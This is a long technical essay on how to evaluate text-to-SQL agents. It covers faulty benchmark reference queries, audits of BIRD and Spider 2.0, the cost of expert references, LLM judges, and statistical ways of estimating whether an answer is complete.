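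When many systems disagree with a reference query, it is reasonable to suspect the reference. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test with queries that differed from the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected these questions and found that the reference was faulty in 31, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two.

They then looked at questions on which CSC-32B had failed BIRD's test outright. At least eight of the other nine systems had also failed on 294 of these. If the references are at fault there as well, even a perfect system could not score much above 80%. The researchers present this as speculation, and it may well be too pessimistic about the references, because ten systems can also fail on a question that is simply difficult, particularly if they rely on similar language models.

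Misleading matches can also occur when the reference is correct. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained models on 2,500 questions that experts had checked and corrected. When they rewarded a model whenever its result matched the reference on one database, the false positive rate averaged 32.8%, so they added an equivalence check to the reward. They measured this rate with VeriEQL, so some of the false positives may be queries that differ from the reference only on implausible data.

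### Databases that could never occur

A solver accepts any database that obeys the declared rules, but people rarely declare every rule that holds. For the March request, it might produce a database in which an order ships a week before the warehouse prints its label. This would prove that the queries are not equivalent, but the wholesaler could reasonably reply that such an order never occurs.

Zhong, Yu and Klein warned in 2020 that random data can make a correct query look wrong. In a table of basketball results, for example, a column that records whether team A won should agree with the two scores. A random database can contain a game that A won with the lower score, and a query that compares the scores will then return a different result from a reference query that reads the column.

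Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, tried to rule out such databases by learning additional rules from the test data. Their program looks for five kinds of regularity in the example database:

- A number stays within a certain range.
- A column holds only a few fixed values.
- A column is never blank.
- One column determines another, as a country's code determines its name.
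- One number is never larger than another.

It found 6,264 candidate rules in BIRD's 11 databases. The language model GPT-5.1 then judged which rules would hold beyond the test data, widened some of the ranges, and kept 1,916 rules. Finding the candidates took about five minutes, and the model's review took two and a half hours.

In the new experiment, the ten systems' scores fell by 8.7 to 12.5 points without these rules and by 6.1 to 8.8 points with them. Between a quarter and a third of the disagreements therefore depended on data that the rules exclude. The objection is partly right, but most of SpotIt's finding still holds.

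Even that estimate may miss some wrong queries, because a rule learned from the test database can exclude the values that would expose a mistake. One BIRD question asks about districts where the average income is more than 8,000 but no more than 9,000. A system's query correctly excludes 8,000, but the reference query includes it. No district in the test data has an income below 8,110, so the results match. If the program turns the observed range into a rule, no counterexample can contain 8,000, and the program misses the difference too. After GPT-5.1 relaxed this rule, SpotIt+ found the counterexample.

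Blank cells are a harder case. One question is about a football team's average score for playing speed. The system's query averages only the scores that exist, while the reference query divides their sum by the total number of rows, including any without a score. The test data has no blanks in this column, so Tremante and colleagues' program adds a rule against them, and the two queries then count as equivalent.

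That may be fair for football statistics, but it would be wrong for the wholesaler. Order 5109 and all the other orders still in the warehouse have no shipping date. If someone asks how many orders are on file and the agent counts the entries in `shipped_on`, it will leave these out. The mistake wouldn't show up in a test copy that happened to contain only shipped orders, and a "never blank" rule learned from that copy would keep it from being found later.

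Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ParSEval*, let the evaluator decide which such assumptions to make. Their tool can check a pair of queries with and without a rule and show where the verdict changes. In their example, the reference query counts the names of the schools in a county, and the agent's query counts the schools' identification codes. If there are three schools, one without a recorded name, the reference query returns 2 and the agent's query returns 3. If we assume that every school has a name, the queries agree. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) also covers rules that change over time, such as a company's approved definition of a business figure.

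Tremante and colleagues also let the people who use the data make the final decision about which rules apply. A typical counterexample has only a few rows, so someone at the wholesaler could quickly say that orders never ship before they have a label but often lack a shipping date.

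## What does a reliable reference cost, and how often is it wrong?

A carefully checked reference takes perhaps an hour of expert time, and it may still be wrong. Most audits of BIRD have concluded that at least a quarter of its questions need some correction. When SpotIt's developers sampled its counterexamples, nearly two thirds were due to a faulty reference.

### How experts make a reference

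For a company's own requests, a thorough procedure would look like this:

1. Someone writes the request and settles what it leaves open, such as whether a part-shipped order counts.
2. Two experts each write a query without seeing the other's.
3. A program runs both queries and lists the rows on which they differ.
4. A third expert looks up those rows and decides which query is right, or rewrites the request if both readings are fair.
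5. The experts revise the query and test it again on data with ties, duplicates and blank cells.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* reports that BIRD's annotators worked double-blind and that experts then reviewed their queries. The Spider 2.0 team checked its examples in two rounds, correcting 45% of them in the first and 5% in the second. Jin, Choi and their colleagues later found faults in more than 60% of the examples they examined, so a low correction rate in the last round of review doesn't show that few errors remain.

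Zhu and Choi used a stricter procedure to correct 2,500 BIRD training questions. An expert worked through a checklist of possible errors, such as mishandled ties, duplicates or missing values, before reading an AI reviewer's report on the same question. A second expert repeated the investigation and checked the correction, and a third stepped in when the two disagreed. About one in six first corrections (16.2%) failed this check, so a single expert's repair isn't reliable either.

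Their program also sent back any corrected query that returned no rows. Without this check, a query with an impossible condition would earn full marks. But the check also removes requests whose right answer is "none". An evaluator who wants to test completeness should keep some of those.

### Comparing the cost with human review

*MCI-SQL* (2026) reports that ten graduate students with a background in database research spent 15 days checking BIRD's 1,534 development questions. They worked through the questions individually, reviewed each other's work and did a final inspection. If each worked eight hours a day, the check took 1,200 hours in total, or about 47 minutes per question. The true figure may be lower, and the students were checking existing references, which should be quicker than writing new ones.

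A reference takes longer to produce when the data is harder. Ma and colleagues spent 50 hours on each dataset of the Data Agent Benchmark, or eight hours or more per question, although that includes the time spent making the data messy.

The following comparison is only illustrative and assumes 500 requests, 20 successive versions of an agent, ten minutes to review an answer and one hour to make a reference.

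| Method | Calculation | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every answer | 500 × 20 × 10 minutes | 1,667 hours |
| An expert makes one reference per request | 500 × 1 hour | 500 hours |

Writing one reference takes as long as reviewing six answers, so references save time from the seventh version onwards. For a single test of one version, reviewing the answers takes only 83 hours. If each reference needs three hours, because two people write it and a third resolves disputes, the two methods take equal time at 18 versions.

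### What erodes the saving

The 500 hours assume that no reference ever needs replacing. If experts have to remake a share *c* of the references before each new version, the total for 20 versions becomes

$$500 \times (1 + 19c) \text{ hours}.$$

With *c* at 10%, this comes to 1,450 hours, and at about 12% the saving is gone.

Changing data is one reason to remake a reference. Emergence AI examined 32 results that did not match the stored answers in Spider2-Snow. It attributed 20 to data that had changed since the answer was stored, five to differences between database products, three to data that the owners had withdrawn and four to faulty queries. In one case, the stored answer counted 465 users, while the current data has 467. The company was explaining its own system's mismatches, so it had an interest in blaming the benchmark, but it lists a cause for every case.

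Rerunning the reference query on current data would fix that count, but it wouldn't help where the tables themselves have changed. Emergence AI found place identifiers in a new format and a column in which city names had replaced postal codes. If the wholesaler split `shipped_on` into one column for the date an order leaves the warehouse and another for the date the courier collects it, an expert would have to revisit every reference that used the old column and decide which date the requester meant.

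Users also make new requests, and good results on old requests may not carry over to them. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents trained text-to-SQL models for a company. One model reached 75.8% on the Spider benchmark, but the company's database would have rejected its queries for 13 of 100 real requests. Liu and colleagues point out that benchmark questions and real ones differ in their tables, SQL dialect and style. An evaluator therefore has to keep adding references for recent requests, even if none of the old references is out of date.

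### An audit of two benchmarks

Jin and colleagues audited BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 distinct questions, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had a published reference query. They worked in three stages:

1. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, examined each item. It ran small queries to test one aspect of the reference at a time and wrote a report.
2. Two researchers independently checked every item that the agent had flagged. When they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the item.
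3. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also added the 161 faulty items that SQL experts at Arcwise had reported in 2024.

They sorted the errors into four types. An item can have several, so the counts add up to more than the totals:

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the request | "more than 100" becomes "at least 100" | 77 | 37 |
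| The query does not fit the data or the tables | a join repeats rows, and the query counts the repeats | 152 | 44 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | "K-12" stands for grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The request is ambiguous | "doctor's diagnosis", which could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| **Items with at least one error** | | **263 of 498 (52.8%)** | **76 of 121 (62.8%)** |

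Misunderstandings of the data are the most common type of error in both BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks what percentage of trading cards without a power value are available in French. The reference query joins the cards to a table of translations and counts the joined rows, so a card with six translations counts six times. It returns 13%, but the correct figure is 48%. Someone who reads the query without knowing that a card can have several translations could easily miss the error.

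### Errors that hide omissions and errors that invent them

Four of the Spider 2.0-Snow references stop too early. They select everything between a start date and an end date, but the database converts the end date to midnight at the start of that day, so the reference result is missing anything that happened later that day.

Suppose the wholesaler recorded the time as well as the date of shipping, and three of the 40 March orders left during the day on 31 March. A reference with this fault returns 37 orders. An agent that lists all 40 then fails the comparison, while one whose query has the same fault lists 37 and passes.

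Other references return too many rows. Five BIRD questions about schools in California, one of which already had another known fault, use a table that lists school districts as well as schools. The references omit the condition `rtype = 'S'`, which would limit the results to schools. The annotators had marked the `rtype` column "unuseful" in the table's description, which the agents under test also receive. If 40 schools and ten districts meet the other conditions, an agent that correctly lists the 40 schools appears to have missed ten rows.

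| Reply | Fault in the reference | Measured completeness | Measured precision | True completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 March orders | leaves out 3 orders | 100% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 37 of the March orders | leaves out 3 orders | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| All 40 schools | adds 10 districts | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 schools and 10 districts | adds 10 districts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 37-order reply is the most troublesome for an evaluator, because it passes and so gives nobody a reason to check the reference.

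### What happened to 16 agents after correction

Jin and colleagues then drew a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41, the wording of the question in 19 and the accompanying notes in 17. They ran 16 openly available agents on the original and corrected questions. Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four lower.

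| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 81% | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | 15 (tied) | 16 |

On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. Faulty items therefore removed about twice as many passes as they added on these questions. The two extremes show that an evaluator can't assume this ratio holds for a particular agent.

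CHESS gained 12 passes on questions where the researchers had changed only the reference query. In 11 of these cases, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference, so the benchmark had been marking right answers wrong. In five of the 12, the old reference counted repeated rows because its author had left out the keyword `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators on two of these questions, so it passed them at first and failed them after the correction.

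Training may teach a model such mistakes. A model that Zhu and Choi trained on uncorrected BIRD data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only five of 30 problems that required it. In the *MCI-SQL* tests, correcting the references raised that system's score on the affected questions from 44.7% to 65.8%, but raised the score of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a model trained on large amounts of SQL data, only from 42.0% to 43.9%. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 may have learned the annotators' habits, or it may just be weaker on those questions.

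The corrections' effect on the ranking is less certain than their effect on the scores. Before any corrections, the 16 agents ranked similarly on the 100 questions and on the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 means the same order), which suggests that the sample was representative. The correlation between the original and corrected versions of the sample was only 0.32, but with so few agents the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Several agents also score within a point or two of each other, which on 100 questions is a difference of only one or two answers.

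Part of the improvement could have come from clearer questions. To test this, the researchers corrected the reference queries but left the questions and notes unchanged. CHESS still came first, with 80%, and Contextual-SQL fell to 13th place, with 69%. Faulty references therefore seem to account for most of the change in these two agents' results.

### How high is the error rate really?

The 52.8% error rate includes ambiguous questions, which arguably aren't errors if their references are defensible. The rate is still high without them. Even if no ambiguous question had another fault, 185 of the 498 BIRD questions (37%) and 58 of the 121 Spider questions (48%) would have an error other than ambiguity.

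The share of reference queries that need rewriting is lower again. Jin and colleagues built on Arcwise's corrections to release two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. According to Zhu and Choi, 26.5% of the items have a new reference query in the version with clearer questions and notes, and 16.1% do in the version that keeps the original wording. These figures are more relevant than the 52.8% to an evaluator who wants to know how often the stored query is wrong. However, the researchers rewrote a higher share in their own sample, 41 queries out of 100, so the boundary between a wrong query and a badly worded question probably depends on who is correcting.

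The audit may also have missed errors, because nobody fully reviewed the items that the AI agent had passed. When Zhu and Choi used a similar reviewer on BIRD's training questions, it found only 24.5% of the errors that experts eventually corrected. But it seems to have flagged only about one in six items there, compared with more than half on Mini-Dev, so the 24.5% may not apply to the audit.

In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) examined 200 random questions from BIRD's development set by hand and judged 34% of the references incorrect. They also describe two earlier audits of BIRD. NL2SQL-BUGs used language models followed by a manual check, and Yang and colleagues looked for errors by hand while developing SQLDriller, an error-detection tool.

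| Audit | Questions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | BIRD development set | 6.9% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 26.9% |
| Arcwise | BIRD Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 from the BIRD development set | 34% |
| Yang and colleagues | BIRD development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |
| Zhu and Choi | 2,500 from the BIRD training set | 61.1% |

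Some of this spread comes from differing definitions of an error. The *MCI-SQL* students corrected a faulty reference query only if doing so changed the result on BIRD's own database, so they left in queries that would fail only on other data. Zhu and Choi counted faults in the notes as well as in the queries and questions. The lowest figure is hard to accept because many later audits have found several times as many errors. The highest depends on a demanding checklist, which some practitioners would consider too strict about ties and duplicates.

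An audit of reference answers can also favour the system whose failures prompted it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *GBV-SQL* that their system's accuracy on Spider's development set rose from 79.6% to 96.5% once they removed questions with faulty references, wording or data. Their investigation began with the system's failures. A search among failures can find references that caused correct answers to be marked wrong, but it misses references that caused wrong answers to be accepted, so the 96.5% is probably too high.

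### How the benchmark teams have responded

The BIRD team has revised its development set at least twice. In September 2023, it reported that it had checked all the cases and fixed every error it found. The corrections alone raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. The team's November 2025 release note describes clearer questions, more accurate notes and corrected queries. Zhou and colleagues write that five PhD students and engineers from industry led this second review, which drew on a year of user feedback.

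Of the 68 faulty references in Zhou and colleagues' sample of 200, 47 were unchanged in the November 2025 release. If their judgements are right, at least 23.5% of the sample still has errors. They also estimate that, at the error rate they found in the original set, a score difference of less than about five points can't reliably show which of two systems is better.

The Spider 2.0 team reworded many of its questions in July 2025 to remove ambiguities, including 71 of the 121 that Jin and colleagues audited. The error rate fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, and the rewording introduced new errors into six questions. One reworded question asks for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths but supplies a formula for deaths per collision, which could exceed 100%. The team also updated the reference queries on 29 October 2025, but the audit used the queries as they stood on 20 August, so the current error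 rate may be lower than 62.8%.

### Using an AI reviewer

The AI agent in Jin and colleagues' audit cost an average of $0.44 per question on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow. At those rates, checking 500 references costs $220 to $555, far less than an expert would charge for 500 hours. The researchers confirmed 228 of the 274 items the agent flagged on BIRD (83%) and 70 of 79 on Spider (89%). An expert still has to check each flag because some are false alarms.

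An AI reviewer's result is less informative when it finds no error than when it flags one. In the annotation procedure that Jin and colleagues propose for new benchmarks, a reference is accepted without further review if the agent finds nothing wrong with it. The agent found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had reported, which supports this procedure. But if it caught only 24.5% of errors, as in Zhu and Choi's data, a set that started with 61% faulty items would still have 46% after every flagged error had been repaired. It is safer to have an expert review the references first and to use the AI reviewer as an additional check.

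Agreement between several models can also help decide where experts should spend their time. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) accepted 1,193 of BIRD's 1,534 development references because three language models agreed on them, which left 341 to examine. In Zhou and colleagues' system, SALUS, four models from different companies each write a query. The system then combines "correct" and "incorrect" votes based on the results, the structure of the queries and the wording of the question. It also learns which models are reliable for which kinds of query. On 298 questions with hand-checked labels, SALUS reached an F1 score of 0.92 at detecting errors, compared with 0.89 for a simple majority vote among the four models.

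These methods rely on the models making different mistakes. If each model is right 65% of the time and errs independently, the chance that all four are wrong is $0.35^4$, or about 1.5%. Zhou and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration. Models trained on similar data will often make the same mistake, and a reference containing that mistake will then look correct.

### Accepting several answers

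Ties are the simplest reason a request can have several right answers, and BIRD has accepted results with or without the tied rows since July 2023. Zhu and Choi also cover requests such as "list any two papers by this author", for which their reference returns all of the author's papers and an answer passes if it contains two of them.

A reliable reference is harder to produce when the request is ambiguous. Emergence AI counted an average of 10 to 12 ambiguous points per question in Spider2-Snow, such as which date column to use, which time zone applies or whether to include blank values. Even ten points with two options each would give a question 1,024 possible readings. Most of them would return the same result or make little sense, but no expert can check them all. It is more practical to run the few most likely readings, see which ones change the result, and either store those results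 as alternatives or reword the request to exclude those readings.

Rewording questions makes scoring fairer but the test less realistic, because real users won't word their requests so carefully. An evaluator can remove some ambiguity without this drawback. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the references strip quotation marks from the text in the results, and an agent that leaves them in fails, although the questions never mention them. Adding a line about the required format would have removed the ambiguity.

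### Adding rows and dating the copy

An evaluator can also add rows like order 5107 to the test database, so that likely mistakes change the result. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The original reference sorts lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00" because 1 comes before 2. None of the recorded laps was slow enough for this to change the answer. Jin and colleagues added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes. Only a query that treats the times as numbers will return that driver.

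Six of the 100 questions received changes of this kind. With the new rows, 11 of the 16 agents scored one to three points lower on the same corrected questions, but the ranking stayed almost the same.

The frozen copy of the data needs a date, as Emergence AI recommends, and the references need version numbers, because correcting them changes the scores. If an expert corrects 50 references between an agent's fifth and sixth versions, the sixth may score higher only because the references changed. The evaluator can check this by rescoring the fifth version's replies against the corrected references, which takes almost no expert time if someone has kept the replies.

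## Can completeness be judged without a reference?

Without a reference, an evaluator can catch some omissions and estimate how many more there might be, but can't measure completeness exactly. Most requests an agent answers in live use will never have a reference. If an expert needs an hour to write each reference, 200 requests a day would require 25 experts working full time.

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) describes two obstacles besides cost: the evaluator may have no access to the database, or the database's tables may keep changing. Arif and Singh warn that an agent can do well in tests before release and then get worse without anyone noticing.

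### LLM judges that have the correct answer

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another system's answer. When a paper reports that its judge agrees with people, the judge was often given the correct result to compare the answer with. That agreement rate doesn't apply to live requests, where no correct result is available.

Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTNLQ*, used a judge of this kind to test a text-to-SQL agent they built at JPMorganChase. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the agent's result and the ground-truth answer and chose one of six codes:

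| Code | Meaning | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| RES1 | The query failed | No |
| RES2 | The result does not contain the correct answer | No |
| RES3 | The result matches the correct answer | Yes |
| RES4 | The query returned nothing | No |
| RES5 | The result contains the correct answer and other values | Yes |
| RES6 | The result is malformed | No |

There is a code for extra values but none for partly missing ones. A result with 39 of the 40 March orders should get RES2, the same code as a result with no correct orders. But because the prompt calls RES5 "Partial Match", the judge might choose that code instead, which would count the result as correct. The examples in the prompt all have a single row, so they don't show which code to use when some rows are missing.

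The judge agreed with people on 231 of 235 answers, and every measure of agreement was above 97%. In all four disagreements, the judge passed an answer that a person had marked wrong, so it passed about 5% of the 78 answers that people marked wrong. One team member checked each of the two sets of answers, apparently while able to see the judge's verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely.

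The judge received only the first 500 characters of each table. That is enough for about 50 order numbers, but only about a dozen rows if each also has a customer and a date. Like the judge in the Chicago crime study, it could therefore pass a result that was missing rows beyond that point. Bogdanov and colleagues found that raising the limit to 10,000 characters changed overall accuracy by only about 0.3%, perhaps because most BIRD answers are short.

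A judge given a reference answer also inherits any errors in it. In BIRD's questions about petrol-station payments, some reference queries ignored the benchmark's definition of total price. When Bogdanov and colleagues corrected for this, their agent's score on those questions rose from 65.6% to 71.9%.

### A harder test on company data

A judge in another study did much worse at rejecting wrong answers. In *BADGER*, Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation tool they built at the analytics company Merkle. They tested it on 150 requests from a financial services client and a retail client. Each request had an expert-written reference query. Three of Merkle's data specialists judged every answer separately, and the majority decided the verdict.

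| Method | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle's two-stage method | 81.5% | 6.9% | 0.72 |
| LLM judge alone | 98.9% | 41.4% | 0.62 |
| Comparison based on BIRD | 54.4% | 10.3% | 0.40 |
| Comparison based on Spider 2.0 | 26.1% | 0% | 0.21 |

The last two rows come from Merkle's own adaptations, so they are not a fair test of the benchmarks' scoring scripts. The LLM judge's figures are more informative. The judge received the request, both queries and up to 100 rows of each result, yet it passed 24 of the 58 answers that people had rejected.

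Part of the gap between 5% and 41% could come from the data, since company reports tend to have more rows and columns than BIRD answers. The people in the Merkle study also labelled the answers without starting from a judge's verdict. Neither study reports how many of the wrong answers were missing rows.

Merkle's two-stage method uses the language model only to work out which columns correspond, which ones identify a row and how much rounding to allow. A program then compares the cells. The method's agreement with people was higher than the LLM judge's, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.245).

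How the method treats missing rows depends on whether the language model finds a column that identifies each row. Suppose the March results list order numbers and customers. The program matches the rows by order number and gives 0 to any order that appears in only one result. If the reference has 40 orders and the agent's query returns 38, with 36 in common, there are 42 distinct orders and the score is 36/42 ≈ 0.86.

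Without an identifier, the program pairs each reference row with the most similar remaining row and averages the scores of the pairs. An agent that returned only the first of the 40 rows would get a perfect score of 1. The program reports the number of unmatched rows, here 39, separately from the score, so the evaluator has to read both.

### Scoring a live request from its wording

Arif and Singh's system, STEF, works without a reference and without access to the database. A language model receives the user's question, the agent's own rewording of it, the agent's SQL query and some rules about the company's data. The scoring has five steps:

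1. The model lists the columns, calculations, conditions and groupings that the question asks for.
2. It makes the same kind of list for the query.
3. It compares the conditions. The query gets 5 points if they all match, 4 if they match but the query adds others, 3 if some are missing or wrong, and 0 if none match.
4. It gives a verdict on the whole query, worth 5 points for "Correct", 3 for "Likely Correct", 2 for "Potentially Incorrect" and 0 for "Incorrect". It also states its confidence in the verdict.
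5. A program combines the points into a score out of 100.

With *f* for the points for conditions, *v* for the verdict and *b* for a possible bonus, the score is

$$\Phi = \frac{f + v + b}{10} \times 100 \times \Gamma.$$

The multiplier $\Gamma$ is 1 if the model's confidence is at least 0.85, 0.8 if it is at least 0.65 but below 0.85, and 0.5 otherwise. The bonus restores the lost point when the company lists the added conditions as harmless.

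Suppose a user who is allowed to see every order asks for the March orders, and the agent adds the condition `region = 'North'`, so the result has only 25 of the 40 orders. The query gets 4 points for its conditions. If the model still considers the query correct, the score is 90, and Arif and Singh recommend no action. If the verdict is "Likely Correct", the score is 70, and a person reviews the query. Whether anyone notices the 15 missing orders therefore depends on the model's verdict.

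Arif and Singh deduct little for extra conditions because in company queries these are often harmless defaults, and they give `status = 'Active'` as an example. But if the wholesaler's orders stop being active once they ship, this condition would remove every order the user wanted, and the query could still score 100.

By default, STEF also ignores a query's row limit if it is 1,000 or more, unless the user asked for a top ten or something similar. If the full answer had 20,000 rows and the agent's query stopped at 1,000, the agent's answer would be 5% complete but lose no points for the limit.

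Arif and Singh scored three agents, which averaged 82.1, 87.4 and 91.3. They used developers' verdicts on a sample of live queries to set the confidence thresholds, but they don't report how often the scores agree with human judgments. An average of 91.3 therefore doesn't show that 91% of the agent's queries were right. A sudden fall in the average after an update could still be a useful warning if someone investigates it.

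### What a judge cannot know without the data

If the user asked what had shipped and the agent's query tests `labelled_on`, a careful judge may notice the mismatch from the column's name. But if the column is called `date_2`, the query alone doesn't show which date it holds. STEF has the model assume that every table and column in the query exists.

Other omissions depend on the values in the tables, so they aren't visible in the query. Some offices might have entered "N" instead of "North", so a condition on "North" would miss their orders. A join might drop orders whose customer has no entry in the customer table.

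Extra information would reveal some of the omissions in the wholesaler's case but not others:

| What the judge receives besides the request | Four orders missed by the query | Two orders left out of the reply | Five parcels not in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query | Only if the column's name gives it away | No | No |
| The query and a description of the tables | Probably | No | No |
| The query's result and the reply | No | Yes | No |
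| The reply and permission to run queries | Yes, if it chooses the right column | Yes | No |
| The reply and the ground-truth answer | Yes | Yes | Only if the answer came from a better source |

"Yes" means that the judge has the information it needs, not that it will notice the omission.

A judge that can run queries is in effect a second agent, and its query is a reference that nobody has checked. If the agent chose the wrong column, a judge that uses the same language model may well choose it too.

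Evaluators of longer written answers sometimes give the judge the source texts instead of a correct answer. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of finding what such an answer leaves out:

- A model splits the sources and the answer into single statements and checks which source statements follow from the answer.
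- A model turns the texts into questions and compares the replies that the answer and the sources give to each.
- A model reads everything at once and lists what is missing.

They tested each method with five language models on answers whose gaps were roughly known. For example, people had recorded whether an answer used one, both or neither of two conflicting texts. The simplest method, which reads everything at once, did best. When it ran on Llama 4, its scores fitted 85% of these labels. The question method reached at most 81%, but its results varied much less between models.

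The two methods gave different estimates of how much was missing. Dejl and colleagues had models answer 500 questions from Reddit, each with three web pages as sources. The most complete model's answers averaged 71% by the question method and 83% by the simple one. The researchers suggest that the question method divides the sources into more facts, which lowers the share an answer covers.

Rows in a table don't have this problem, because everyone can count them the same way. But language models are poor at noticing removed items, so finding which orders are missing from a list of 4,000 is better suited to a database query than to a language model judge.

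### Sampling the rows the agent left out

An evaluator can randomly sample the rows excluded from the answer and have a person decide whether each one belongs in it. If three of 300 sampled rows belong, about 1% of all excluded rows probably do.

Finding none is harder to interpret. If a share *e* of the excluded rows belongs in the answer, the chance that a sample of *n* rows contains none of them is about $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *e*, at 95% confidence:

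$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 rows, the limit is about 1%. If the agent excluded 100,000 rows, as many as 1,000 of them may belong in the answer. If its 36-row reply contains 34 correct orders, completeness could then be from 3% to 100%.

A smaller table helps, but a sample can still miss every omitted order. If the wholesaler has 4,000 orders and the agent's reply excludes 3,964, including six that belong in the reply, a random sample of 300 excluded orders would contain none of the six about 62% of the time. The evaluator could then conclude only that no more than 37 orders are missing, so the reply is at least 48% complete.

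Lawyers use the same check when they search with software for relevant documents to hand over in a lawsuit. They sample the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant and estimate what share of them are relevant. This is called an elusion test, because those documents eluded the search. The test works better in lawsuits because a search may find thousands of relevant documents. If the software finds 20,000 and sets aside 980,000, an upper limit of 1% allows for up to 9,800 missing documents, so the search is at least 67% complete. The same limit is too loose to show whether a 36-row answer is complete.

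Using a larger sample soon becomes impractical for short answers. To show that the reply with 34 correct orders is at least 90% complete, an evaluator has to rule out that four or more orders are missing. With 100,000 excluded rows, this means checking a sample of about 52,700.

Checking where omissions are likely finds more of them for the same effort. For the March request, a person could check every order that left in the last week of February or the first week of April, every order labelled in March and every order without a shipping date. Blair and Maron similarly drew their samples from groups of documents they expected to contain many relevant ones. However, finding no omissions in these checks gives no evidence about the rest of the table.

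If a simple rule can decide whether a row belongs in the answer, a program can apply it to every row, and the rule is then a reference query. Sampling is worthwhile mainly when someone has to read each record, for example to find customer complaints about damaged packaging. The sample should contain only rows that the requester is allowed to see.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture estimates how many items exist from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

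Suppose two people search the wholesaler's messages for complaints about packaging. One finds 80 and the other finds 60, with 48 in common. The second person found 48 of the first person's 80, or 60%. If the second person also found 60% of all the complaints, then their 60 finds imply a total of 100. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers found and *m* for the overlap,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100.$$

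The first search is therefore about 80% complete. Together, the two people found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 complaints, so about eight are still missing. The estimate of 100 could be off by about eight in either direction from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the two searches succeed and fail independently. Suppose another 50 complaints are in scanned letters that neither person can search. The two people still find 80 and 60 complaints, with 48 in common, so the estimate is still 100 although the true total is 150. Their combined list appears 92% complete but is only 61% complete.

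The scanned letters are an extreme case, but the same thing happens whenever items hard for one search to find are also hard for the other. The two searches then overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimated total is too low and completeness looks too high. If each search tends to find what the other misses, the error is in the opposite direction.

Two AI agents are a poor choice for this method if they use the same model. If both test `labelled_on`, they return the same 38 orders, and the estimate is 38 × 38 / 38 = 38. Both answers appear complete, although each misses four orders and includes two wrong ones.

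Wrong items also distort the estimate. Suppose one agent returns the correct 40 orders and the other returns the faulty list of 38, with 36 orders in common. The formula gives about 42, but removing the two wrong orders first gives the correct 40. So someone has to check both lists for wrong items before using the formula.

Two separately kept records are more likely to be independent. Suppose the courier's list of March collections is also incomplete. It has 36 parcels, 32 of which appear among the 40 orders in the wholesaler's table. The estimated total is 40 × 36 / 32 = 45, which includes the five parcels that nobody entered. Both records might still miss the same parcels, for example if the warehouse and the courier are both careless on the last day of the month.

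### Reasoning from what the database contains

A company often knows that part of a table is complete. For instance, once a regional office confirms that it has entered all its orders, nobody needs to estimate how many are missing. *Completeness of Queries over Incomplete Databases* (Razniewski and Nutt, 2011) studies how to work out from such facts which queries are sure to return complete answers.

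Razniewski's thesis sets out the theory using two databases. The ideal database $D^i$ holds everything that is true, and the available database $D^a$ holds the part that people have entered. Every row in $D^a$ is also in $D^i$. The result of a query *Q* is complete if

$$Q(D^a) = Q(D^i).$$

A completeness statement guarantees that a table has every row that meets a certain condition. For example, the wholesaler might state that its orders table is complete for the North.

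- A query for northern orders shipped in March is sure to be complete. Any order that belongs in its result is a northern order, so the statement guarantees that the order is in the table, and the query returns it.
- A query for all orders shipped in March is not. The South could have shipped an order in March that nobody entered. The statement about the North would still be true, but the result would be missing a row.

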